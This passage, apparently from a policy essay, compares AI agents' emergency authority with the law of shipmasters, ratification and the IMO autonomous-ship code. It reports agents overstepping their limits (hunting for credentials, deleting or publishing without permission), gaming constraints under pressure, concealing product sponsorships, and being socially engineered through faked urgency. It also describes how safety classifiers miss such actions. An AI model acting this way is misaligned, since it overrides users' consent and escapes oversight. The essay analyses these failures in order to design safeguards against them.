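In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer users a choice between approaches. It stopped to request missing passwords or access in 12 per cent of cases, and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent.

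These figures are encouraging, but they cover only the times Claude asked a question. They leave out the times it should have asked but went ahead, which matter most here. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also sorted the questions by reason, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

But agents sometimes go ahead on their own. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent understands what the user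 wants and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve.

One of these incidents is much like a master's emergency. An agent at Anthropic was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Like a master whose ship could not go on, the agent had lost the ordinary means of finishing the job and found another. A prudent owner would clearly have preferred a late report to a public one. The classifier blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user.

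Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The classifier let through about nine of them (17 per cent), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. It treated "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Lamb & Co. made the same kind of mistake at St Thomas when they took Peter Blake's silence to mean that he wanted the usual routine.

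A stricter reviewer would catch more dangerous actions but also flag more harmless ones. The quick first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed only 6.6 per cent of overeager actions, but it flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, which would be 850 in a sample of 10,000. The slower second stage cut that to about 40 but let more of the dangerous actions through. If the user had been asked about all 850, he might soon have stopped reading the questions, and the extra caution would have achieved very little.

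Agents may also persuade themselves, or their reviewers, that overstepping is justified. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't convince it that, for example, the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. When Anthropic showed the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. This doesn't prove that agents invent excuses, since the longer record might have been harder to follow. Judges were similarly cautious about relying on masters' own explanations. In *The Amelie*, the evidence that mattered came from surveyors whom the master had not chosen.

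Strangers can exploit an agent's willingness to help in a crisis. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a 2026 study by Shapira and others in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing private details, such as bank accounts and medical records, after someone other than the owner made the request sound urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before obeying a stranger, but obeyed anyway. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that knowing when to ask is not enough. The email case also suggests that people will fake urgency if it widens an agent's powers.

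None of this directly tests whether agents ask when they should. A direct test would pair tasks in which a sensible assistant would stop to ask with similar tasks in which the assistant would carry on, and count each time an agent wrongly carried on or wrongly stopped, keeping the two errors separate.

### When nobody answers

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and auto mode adds written rules about authority. Its classifier treats only what the user has asked for as authorised, and anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised "until the user says otherwise". This is narrower than implied authority in the law of agency, under which the office assistant in Desai and Riedl's example could choose a $150 courier without asking. Ordinary edits never reach the classifier, though, so in practice an agent has wide freedom over routine work and very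 little over anything dangerous.

Some of the rules protect people other than the user. By default, the classifier blocks changes to shared resources and to jobs the agent did not create. The owners of those resources and jobs are in something like the position of the cargo owners. The ban on sending code or secrets to outsiders is stricter. The classifier is designed never to approve such a command, so a user who wants it run has to run it himself or leave auto mode.

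When an agent's action is blocked, the agent is instructed to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about one session in ten included at least one block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and turn to the user. If it is running where it has no way to reach a person, the program shuts down.

A master who tried to reach the owner and got no reply regained his power to act, whereas an agent in auto mode that gets no reply loses the power to continue. This is sensible for most programming, because unfinished code, like rosewood stored in a shed, can safely wait until morning. It is less sensible when stopping does damage, for example if an agent has moved half the records in a live database and customers can't use it until someone moves the rest or returns the first half.

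The essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* recommends avoiding most such dilemmas by giving agents only work that is bounded, observable and reversible, and leaving irreversible financial transactions to people. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow. The agent at PocketOS was also doing a routine task when it found the key. Whether a task is reversible depends on everything the agent can reach while doing it, which the person assigning the task may not know.

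## Can an emergency rule be written for AI agents?

An emergency rule for AI agents is possible, but a safe one would give them much less power than a shipmaster had. A master's emergency powers depended partly on his being unable to get instructions in time, but an agent can nearly always send a message.

### Two readings of the duty to ask

A strict reading of the telegraph cases leaves an AI agent almost no emergency power. The bank that lent on the *Julia Blake*'s cargo lost its claim partly because St Thomas had a working telegraph, and an AI agent has a better means of communication wherever it runs. An agent that meets a problem outside its instructions would therefore have to ask and wait for the reply, however long that takes.

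There is a good argument for limiting an AI agent to the powers its user has granted, even in an emergency. Most digital work can wait until morning, and a user can easily add to an agent's powers in advance. A shipowner could not foresee every accident on a two-year voyage, and could hardly amend his instructions once the ship had left. A user who wants an agent to restart a stalled server at night can say so in a sentence, and add another the next day if something else goes wrong. There is therefore less reason to presume that a user would have wanted to grant a power he left out.

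The other reading relies on *The Hamburg*, which required a master to ask only if a reply was likely to come in time. An agent can easily send a message, but the people who must answer have limited time and attention, and a sleeping engineer may not reply for six hours. On this reading, an agent should ask, but may act if no answer comes before waiting becomes too harmful.

A power cut in San Francisco one Saturday in December 2025 showed how waiting can go wrong. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was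 new.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a team can answer ten questions a minute. Waits stay short if nine arrive each minute, but if twenty arrive each minute, 300 questions will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car's question will wait half an hour for an answer.

A rule that always makes an agent wait is therefore unsafe where waiting does harm, as when a car stays stopped at a junction. The second reading is better in principle, but applying it requires a way to tell when waiting does too much harm.

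### A simple rule for when to ask

The following rule is only an illustration, and no court or regulator has adopted it. An agent should ask first when

*p* × *L* > *D* + *I*

Here *p* is the chance that the principal would refuse, *L* is the loss if the act is wrong, *D* is the loss from waiting for an answer, and *I* is the loss from interrupting someone. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the principal can stop a bad act, but the delay and the interruption cause a loss of *D* + *I*.

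Suppose an agent looks after a company's server overnight. At 2 a.m. it finds that the disk has 60 gigabytes free and is filling at 20 gigabytes an hour, so it will be full at 5 a.m. The company's website will then stop taking orders, which will cost £500 an hour until the engineer starts work at 8 a.m. Waking the engineer would cost £50 in overtime and lost sleep.

The agent could pause the weekly report jobs, which are writing nearly all the new data. There is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer would object, and late reports would cost £100. The agent could also delete old backups. There is a 5 per cent chance that the engineer would object to that, but if the backups hold the only copy of records the company must keep, losing them would cost £40,000.

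| Act | *p* × *L* | *D* + *I* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the report jobs | 10% × £100 = £10 | £50 | Act and leave a message |
| Delete backups, engineer can answer before 5 a.m. | 5% × £40,000 = £2,000 | £50 | Ask |
| Delete backups, no answer until 8 a.m. | 5% × £40,000 = £2,000 | £1,500 + £50 = £1,550 | Wait and let the disk fill |
| The same, if the agent puts the chance of refusal at 3% | 3% × £40,000 = £1,200 | £1,550 | Delete the backups |

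The agent should take any harmless step that gives it more time before it works out how much harm waiting would do. Once it has paused the reports, the disk almost stops filling, so waiting does almost no harm. Deleting the backups without asking would then make sense only if the chance of refusal were below about 0.1 per cent. Judges reasoned in much the same way that a master who could store cargo cheaply had no need to sell it.

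The general idea behind the rule is old. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites Horvitz's 1999 work on using decision theory to choose between acting and consulting the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds two more choices, staying silent and offering help that the user can reject. The agent with the full disk could, for example, list backups for the engineer to delete in the morning.

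### The cost of a question depends on the other questions

The £50 figure for waking the engineer is too simple if other agents need him too. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search company records for missing information, ask the person, or do work that does not depend on the answer. The model has separate costs for delay, searching, sending a question and answering it.

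One result is that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the work continues. Our agent should therefore send its question about the backups at 2 a.m., when three hours remain, rather than at 4.55. It can then look for the company's policy on keeping backups and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. But each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is an even chance that the policy is on file, and a search finds a filed policy half the time, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. After one failure the chance is about 17 per cent, and after two it is 10 per cent.

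The model also shows that the best order for the person to answer questions depends on the whole queue, so it can't be found by scoring each agent separately. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask.

Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, but in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. If the engineer refused dangerous requests at that rate, asking about the backups would prevent only £272 of the £2,000 expected loss. Asking would be less useful and the deletion would still be as dangerous, which is a reason to make some acts impossible for the agent.

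### Why a ladder is safer than the agent's own estimates

The rule's main weakness is that the agent has to supply the numbers. In the example, it deletes the backups if it estimates a 3 per cent chance of refusal and keeps them if it estimates 5 per cent. Few people could estimate such a chance that precisely, and AI models tend to be overconfident about their own work.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini agents, after finishing their tasks, estimated a 77 per cent success rate when the real rate was 22 per cent. Telling an agent to look for bugs in its work usually made its estimates more accurate, but they were still too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models stayed overconfident partway through long tasks, and that more capable models were not consistently better. These studies are old for such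 a fast-moving field, and they tested predictions of success, not judgements of consent. But Anthropic's classifier, which had to judge consent, often got it wrong.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but not as probabilities. Graduated powers, like the shipmaster's, which ran from buying supplies to selling the ship, need only a ranking, and people can agree on that ranking before anything goes wrong. The natural way to rank an agent's acts is by how easily someone can undo them. If nobody answers, the agent may take steps that it can reverse completely, but it may not delete, pay, publish or send anything, whatever it thinks the owner would say.

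In the example, an agent that follows the ladder can lose at most £1,500, by letting the website go down for three hours, while an agent that follows its own estimates can lose £40,000. The ladder will sometimes make an agent wait when a sensible person would act, and if the server held a hospital's records, the outage could be worse than the deletion. Such a server needs an engineer who is awake, or spare disk space that the agent has permission to use.

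In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) build a ladder of this kind for agents' tools, with five classes ranging from acts that only read data to acts that nobody can undo. Fixed rules assign the class from the tool and the exact command, without using the model's judgement. The software treats any command it does not recognise as irreversible, and by default it asks for approval in the top three classes.

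The strictest test applies to acts that the agent can supposedly reverse exactly. It requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can restore that state without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A saved copy of a file is not always enough. In one experiment, restoring the old version wiped out a colleague's later work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly points out that restoring a file on one computer does not recall a version the company has already released.

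People sometimes disagree about which class an act belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's own ratings with AI help and agreed with 75. When he disagreed, he was usually more cautious, putting 67 acts in a higher class and six in a lower one.

The ladder also requires approval often. When Waghmare and Sufi applied it to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, they found it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times a run. That was only nine more than under a crude rule that required approval before every change. In 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful step, the ladder would have required approval before all 29 steps, compared with 18 under the crude rule. It would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The recordings cannot show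 whether a person would have refused approval.

A reversible act can still do damage. If an agent pauses a payment system and restarts it an hour later, customers will still have missed an hour of payments. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore classifies acts by the damage they could do as well as by whether anyone can undo them. Its approval system checks a list of forbidden acts first, then a list of permitted ones, and sends everything else to a person. An emergency rule could be a second, slightly longer list of permitted acts that applies only when nobody has answered in time.

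### Faked emergencies

If an emergency widens an agent's powers, some people will invent emergencies. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests agents against a scammer played by another language model. The scammer builds trust, invents urgency or claims authority, and may turn to emotional pressure if the agent refuses.

To guard against dishonest masters, courts looked for surveyors whom the master had not chosen. An agent can similarly check claims through a separate channel. For example, it could compare an alert about a full disk with the storage provider's own meter before relying on the alert. It should never accept a stranger's word that the owner has approved something.

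This works well against false messages but poorly against staged emergencies. A criminal who wants a company's backups deleted, so that it will pay a ransom for its data, could fill the disk with junk. Every meter would then show a full disk. Surveys had the same limit, since a surveyor could confirm that a ship was leaking without knowing whether somebody had bored the hole.

A fixed list of emergency actions protects better against faked emergencies because it leaves an attacker little to gain. If a full disk only allows the agent to pause some reports, faking one achieves almost nothing. Whoever writes the list still has to consider how an attacker could use each action. Pausing a security scan is also easy to reverse, but an attacker could fake a full disk to stop the scan before breaking in.

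### Agents that argue themselves into necessity

An agent may also convince itself, on its own, that it faces an emergency. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents given an urgent task that they could not finish within the rules. They rarely broke a rule at once, but after several failures they began to describe a firm limit as a guideline, and then exceeded it to achieve the user's goal. When the researchers removed the signs of urgency but kept the task impossible to finish within the rules, the agent apologised and refused.

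Agents' excuses for breaking rules often sound like a plea of necessity. *Agentic Pressure* (2026), which scores agents' reasoning, has a category for agents that say high stakes justify breaking a rule. Its example is an agent that puts saving the user from financial ruin above the policy. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a Gemini model refused a direct instruction to reach a hospital's billing target by coding treatments as more expensive ones. Under financial incentives instead of that instruction, it rewrote the programs that assigned the codes and checked the claims.

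None of these agents had an emergency exception to rely on. A written one ("you may exceed your permissions if it is necessary to prevent serious harm") would have made their arguments easier to make. Lord Coleridge asked in the *Mignonette* case who was to judge necessity. An agent that wants to act should not be the one to judge whether its action is necessary.

The alternative is to define the emergency by facts that a separate program can check. For example, a rule could let the agent pause reports if the disk will fill within three hours and the engineer has not answered two calls. The permission system should enforce the rule, so that the agent cannot delete a backup however good its argument is.

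The main objection to fixed lists is that they fail when something unforeseen happens, which is when masters most needed their powers. Unlike a list, Sir Montague Smith's test of the wise and prudent man could cover any disaster. I think losing that coverage is acceptable for most software, because people can usually be reached within hours and can repair most of the harm caused by delay. A fixed list also changes the legal character of the power, because an agent that follows one is using authority its principal gave it in advance and hardly needs agency of necessity.

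### One mistake in many copies

A bad master could ruin one voyage, but thousands of companies may run the same AI model, and a flaw in its judgement can affect them all on the same night. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly declaring an emergency on any given night. If their mistakes are independent, there will be about ten a night, and engineers can deal with them. If every copy makes the mistake under the same conditions, there will be none on most nights and 1,000 on about one night in a hundred. The average is still ten a night, but no team of engineers is ready for 1,000 false emergencies at once.

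An obvious safeguard is for the system to alert a person and suspend the copies' emergency powers if an unusual number of them declare an emergency within an hour. But real emergencies can also affect many agents at once, as the San Francisco power cut did, and freezing every taxi where it stood would have made things worse. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and the internet, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. It suggested this is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

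Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively. A car is in a safe default state when it is parked, but not when it is waiting in a junction. Similarly, the developer of an agent that moves records between two databases should decide beforehand at which points the agent can safely stop, and whether it should finish or reverse the move if it is between those points and nobody answers.

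### The code for autonomous ships

Shipping regulators have had to answer many of these questions for ships that steer themselves. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July but is not binding, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says the code covers ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

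IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* lets the software make short-term decisions, such as altering course or speed to avoid a collision. If conditions call for a departure from the voyage plan, the software should alert the master, and it should be unable to change the plan without the master's approval. An autonomous ship could not do by itself what Captain Barkman of the *Hope* did when he lost his charter at Valparaiso and took copper ore to Wales instead.

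The Code also reverses the old effect of an emergency. An emergency in a foreign port widened the powers of the master, who was on the spot. Under the Code, when an emergency alarm sounds, the master and other designated people should be able to take control from the software until the emergency is over. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

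If a ship leaves the conditions in which it can operate safely, it should tell the people responsible and enter a fallback state that its designers have chosen and assessed in advance. The fallback should not create an intolerable risk of its own, and a ship may need several independent fallbacks, depending on the risks. A ship that loses contact after a security incident should stay in a fallback state until it has secure communications again. If an intruder gets into the control centre, the ship should cut the connection and either fall back or take orders from another control station. Being out of contact therefore does not give the software wider powers, although it did give them to Captain Locke of the *Karnak*.

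Several other rules deal with confusion among the people in charge:

- Several masters may serve on one voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time.
- A new master should have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over.
- Two places should never be able to control the ship at once, and both the ship and the control centre should show clearly which one has control.
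- A problem that affects more than one ship should set off an alarm.

The ship's systems should keep records for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct what the software decided. That is a sensible minimum for investigating a collision but short for a commercial dispute. The insurers of the *Sarah Ann* sued about six years after the master sold the brig. A company that lets agents use emergency powers should keep similar records of their decisions for as long as anyone could bring a claim.

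In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built a system based on a draft of the Code. The system combines a fixed list with an AI model's judgement. If the ship meets something unusual, such as a boat on fire, the system works out a few short manoeuvres that keep to open water. An AI model then uses the camera image to pick one, or holds the ship in place, until a human operator takes over. The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and in a live run on the water. In scenes with fires, it kept the ship further from the danger.

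This seems to be the most promising answer to the objection that lists are inflexible. The model can respond to an unforeseen hazard, but it can choose only among moves that have already passed a safety check. An agent with a full disk could likewise be limited to pausing jobs, compressing files or renting £20 of extra storage. A bad argument might persuade it to choose the wrong option, but it could not delete the backups.

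### Why the master is still human

Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, however much the software does. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is.

International law gives a strong reason for this. The Code's preamble requires autonomous ships to conform to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* explains that article 94 of the convention requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers. The duty to rescue people at sea also applies to the ship through its master. Bouyayachen's *Is the Captain a Code?* describes the master as the main human link through which a state controls the ships that fly its flag. A state can train, license and prosecute a person, but it has no similar control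 over a navigation program.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that an engineer can assign tasks to an AI system, but the system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a legal duty or be liable for breaking one. If software were the ship's master, nobody would owe the master's legal duties.

Keeping a human as master does not ensure that he can do the job. Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible but lacks the information, time or means to act. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) finds the human oversight requirement in a late draft of the code hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of an autonomous ship. If a person must always be ready to take over, it is unclear how autonomous any function is.

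Taking over is also slow. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels that suggest operators would need more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and a survey that suggests officers on ordinary merchant ships might need minutes. The fallback therefore has to keep the ship safe until the human master is ready to command it.

The master ashore is at least qualified and on duty, while the person whose agent runs overnight often is not. A company that wants an agent to use powers on the upper rungs of the ladder should name someone responsible for it at each hour, and should withdraw those powers when nobody is on duty. This costs money, but otherwise the hardest questions would go to someone who is asleep.

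### What nobody has tested yet

The IMO plans a trial period, which it calls an experience-building phase, before it makes the Code binding. Its safety committee is due to start work on the framework for this trial in December 2026. The IMO expects to draft the binding version in 2028, adopt it by the middle of 2030 and bring it into force at the start of 2032.

The largest open question is whether one person can safely supervise several ships. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that this works reliably in realistic conditions. They cite a controlled study in which operators did worse with three vessels than with one. Whether operators had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also affected how well they took over. Much of the expected saving from autonomous ships depends on sharing operators, so owners will have a strong reason to try it.

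Neves da Luz argues that the trial should do more than count voyages without accidents. It should cover handovers between control centres, weak connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. It should also test whether a ship with no crew can pick people out of the water and look after them. Near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages, because they show when a master can no longer use their authority.

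Companies could run most of these tests on software agents much sooner and more cheaply. For example, they could fill the disk on a spare server, leave the agent's calls unanswered, and check the next morning whether it has deleted the backups.

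## Can people ratify what an AI agent did without permission?

Under American law, people probably cannot ratify what an AI agent did without permission, because ratification requires an agent and the law does not count a computer program as one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, takes this position in a comment that calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, a person whose AI agent books the wrong flight has no agent's act to ratify, because legally he booked it himself.

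Developers can still borrow the idea by having software hold an agent's act until the user approves it, or keep the act easy to undo for a while. The old requirements of ratification are a useful test of whether such an approval is meaningful.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

The comment is less settled than it sounds. Kolt notes that it applies only "at present" and that the Institute cited a single article for it, omitting earlier scholarship on the other side. Some scholars would treat a computer like a human agent whenever somebody uses it like one. Kolt, drawing on the legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White, suggests that the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy.

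Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar Kolt quotes, makes a strong objection to this. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency law would therefore free users from liability just when their software did something they had never allowed, and nobody could collect damages from the software instead.

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems, not to settle the question, and one rule he cites closely resembles the shipmaster's position. An agent ordinarily needs the principal's consent to hand work to a subagent, but may do so without consent in an emergency if he cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. Some AI agents can create other agents, so their developers have to decide whether an agent should ever be allowed to create one when its principal hasn't answered its question.

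Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then ask how software engineers could do both. They would not apply the law directly, partly because an agency relationship needs consent from both sides and software cannot consent. They also worry that companies would use their agents' supposed independence to escape responsibility.

Cheong and colleagues think the fit is worse still, because an AI agent cannot reliably perform an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper with a similar argument, uses examples to show that the roles are hard to assign. A traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book a seat is the outsider in the transaction, because the software acts for the airline. If a literary agency uses AI to pitch a novel to publishers, the company is the novelist's agent. The software cannot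 even be the company's subagent, since a subagent would have to answer personally to the novelist and put her interests ahead of the company's. The paper concludes that the company should take full responsibility for what its software does.

Only the principal can ratify what an agent did without permission. If the airline's software sells a seat too cheaply, the traveller's approval cannot bind the airline. If a shop's agent deletes customers' records, the shop can accept its own loss but not the customers'.

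These writers all agree that agency law cannot be applied to AI agents as it stands. Desai and Riedl's approach seems the most useful here, because designers can learn from the requirements of ratification even if no court would apply them.

### What binds the user in the meantime

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. Although the Act calls these programs agents, its official comments treat them as tools and generally hold the person who uses a tool responsible for the results.

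The Act lets a person undo an error he made while dealing with another party's automated system if the system gave him no chance to correct it. He must report the error promptly and return what he received without having benefited from it. This clearly helps a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but it may not help one whose AI agent orders 100 instead of 10, because the Act refers to an error made by the individual.

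The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. If the parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, that agreement applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to take it. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

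Desai and Riedl discuss the fear that an agent might order a thousand pizzas. Under the optional article, a pizzeria that received such an order from a small flat should probably call before making them. If the agent ordered three pizzas instead of two, the pizzeria would have no reason to suspect anything, and the user would have to pay.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is an early case on who is responsible for an AI system. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Because the tribunal found that the airline had negligently misinformed him, it did not need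 to decide whether a chatbot could be an agent.

Later rulings have dealt with related questions. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an agent of employers. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. In March 2026, according to Desai and Riedl, a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in a dispute over website access with Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent had used Amazon's site without identifying itself. None of these rulings settles whether a user can reject a purchase that his own AI agent made without permission.

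When a shipmaster exceeded his authority, the shipowner was not bound by the bargain unless he ratified it. Under the rules on automated contracts, however, an AI agent's user is probably bound from the start, and refusing to ratify may not release them. To be able to refuse the contract, the user needs software that stops before committing them or a seller who agrees to let them cancel.

### Three ways to build approval

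| | Hold the act until the user approves | Act now, with a set period to undo it | Act now and review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A draft email or a proposed code change | A refundable booking or a file in a recycle bin | A bank transfer or a published document |
| If the user never answers | Nothing happens | The act becomes final | The act is already final |
| What approval does | Lets the agent act | Ends the chance to undo the act | Records that the user accepts the result |

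Approving an act held in a staging area is, strictly speaking, permission in advance, because the act has not happened yet. This design protects the user most but also causes the most delay. Allowing a set period to undo the act suits work that cannot wait for an answer, provided that no outsider relies on the act in the meantime. Only the last design depends on true ratification, and it protects the user least.

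An agent can also switch from the first design to another by mistake. OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, was supposed to ask before taking any significant or irreversible step. In February 2025 it bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. As Desai and Riedl recount, he found out from a credit card notification, which gave him time to cancel the order or dispute the charge. The card company's notification worked as a separate safeguard when Operator's approval step failed.

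### What the user has to know

Ratification requires the user to know the important facts, but an AI agent does so much that its user may struggle to learn them. If an agent takes 3,000 steps overnight, a user who spends ten seconds on each will need more than eight hours to review them.

A user does not need to read all 3,000 steps. At the rate in Anthropic's study of business customers, only about 24 would appear irreversible, and he could examine those in half an hour. He would also want to see any step that cost money, affected someone else's property or broke an instruction.

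Choosing what to show him is the hard part, because a short summary can leave out the important fact. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks for a record player costing less than $450. The company behind the agent earns a commission from one shop, so the agent buys a record player there for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. An approval screen that showed only the $350 price would make this look like a good deal. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Wu and others of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

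A human agent has a duty to tell the principal such things and, as Kolt notes, must prove that he disclosed enough. Kolt adds that researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. Desai and Riedl want agents to explain any irreversible step before taking it, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. They also warn that the explanation may not match how the system reached its decision. The approval screen should therefore take the price, recipient and list of changed files from the system's own records, and show the agent's reasons separately.

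### Approving the whole, and in time

The rule that an owner had to ratify the whole bargain makes sense when an AI agent makes a single purchase, but an agent working overnight may do dozens of unrelated things. A user should be able to keep a repaired program and still object that the agent copied customer data to an outside service during the repair.

Some acts depend on each other. Suppose an agent books a flight for £200 and then a non-refundable hotel room for £400 in the same city. If the user rejects only the flight, he still has to pay for the room but has no flight to get there. The software should hold both bookings until he approves them, or book the hotel only after he has accepted the flight. A developer has to work out these links beforehand, because the user will see two separate charges when he is asked to approve them.

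A time limit protects the other party as well as the user. Suppose the agent orders 100 chairs at £40 each, and the user has seven days to reject the order. If the price falls to £35, he can reject the order, buy the chairs at the new price and save £500. If it rises, he can approve the original order. The seller bears this risk for a week without compensation. Judge Putnam objected to the same unfairness in the *Eliza Lines*. A seller who offers such a period will probably charge for it or keep it short.

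The chance to undo an agent's change should end when somebody else relies on it, even if the user was promised a day. If an agent edits a shared document at noon and a colleague builds on the edit at one o'clock, undoing it at two will damage the colleague's work. Acts held for the user's approval should expire too, since a price or a file may have changed by the time the user approves.

### What silence should mean

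If the software is holding an act for approval, it has to treat silence as a refusal. Otherwise the agent could get permission for anything by asking at midnight and setting a deadline of 1 a.m.

If the agent has already acted and the user can still undo the action, someone eventually has to be able to treat it as final. The user's silence should count as ratification only after he has opened a notice containing as much information about the action as the owners of the *Eliza Lines* had about their loan. If he has never seen the notice, his silence is not evidence of what he wants.

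Even then, silence should make the result final but not widen the agent's powers. A user who ignores a £10 charge may have decided that disputing it is not worth ten minutes. If the software treats his silence as standing permission to spend £10, he may soon have a hundred such charges.

### When people approve without reading

Approval protects nobody if the reviewer is not paying attention, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed how easily that happens. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom Kolt quotes, see a deeper problem in companies asking people to check systems designed to outperform people. A second AI system can help with the volume of checking, but Kolt warns that it can fail in the same ways as the first and lead people to trust the agent too much.

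A user who carelessly approves an agent's act may be worse off than one who never approves it, because approval could transfer responsibility to the user, who understands the act least. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is usually bound by it, and a company could argue that clicking "approve" shows that the user took the risk. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers already use their terms of service to limit what users can claim.

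The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic's users objected to Claude's plans far more often than to individual approval prompts, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. A company that wants to rely on approvals should test its reviewers with planted mistakes and discount approvals from people who miss most of them.

### When approval rewards overreach

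A user will naturally want to keep a good result even if the agent broke a rule to get it. But keeping it may teach the agent or its developer that breaking the rule was right.

Suppose an unauthorised shortcut saves £20 in 95 cases out of 100 and causes £1,000 of damage in the other five. It loses an average of £31 per use (0.95 × £20 − 0.05 × £1,000). A user who judges by results will approve it 95 times out of 100. If a developer trains the next version of the agent on those approvals, that version will learn to take a shortcut that loses money on average.

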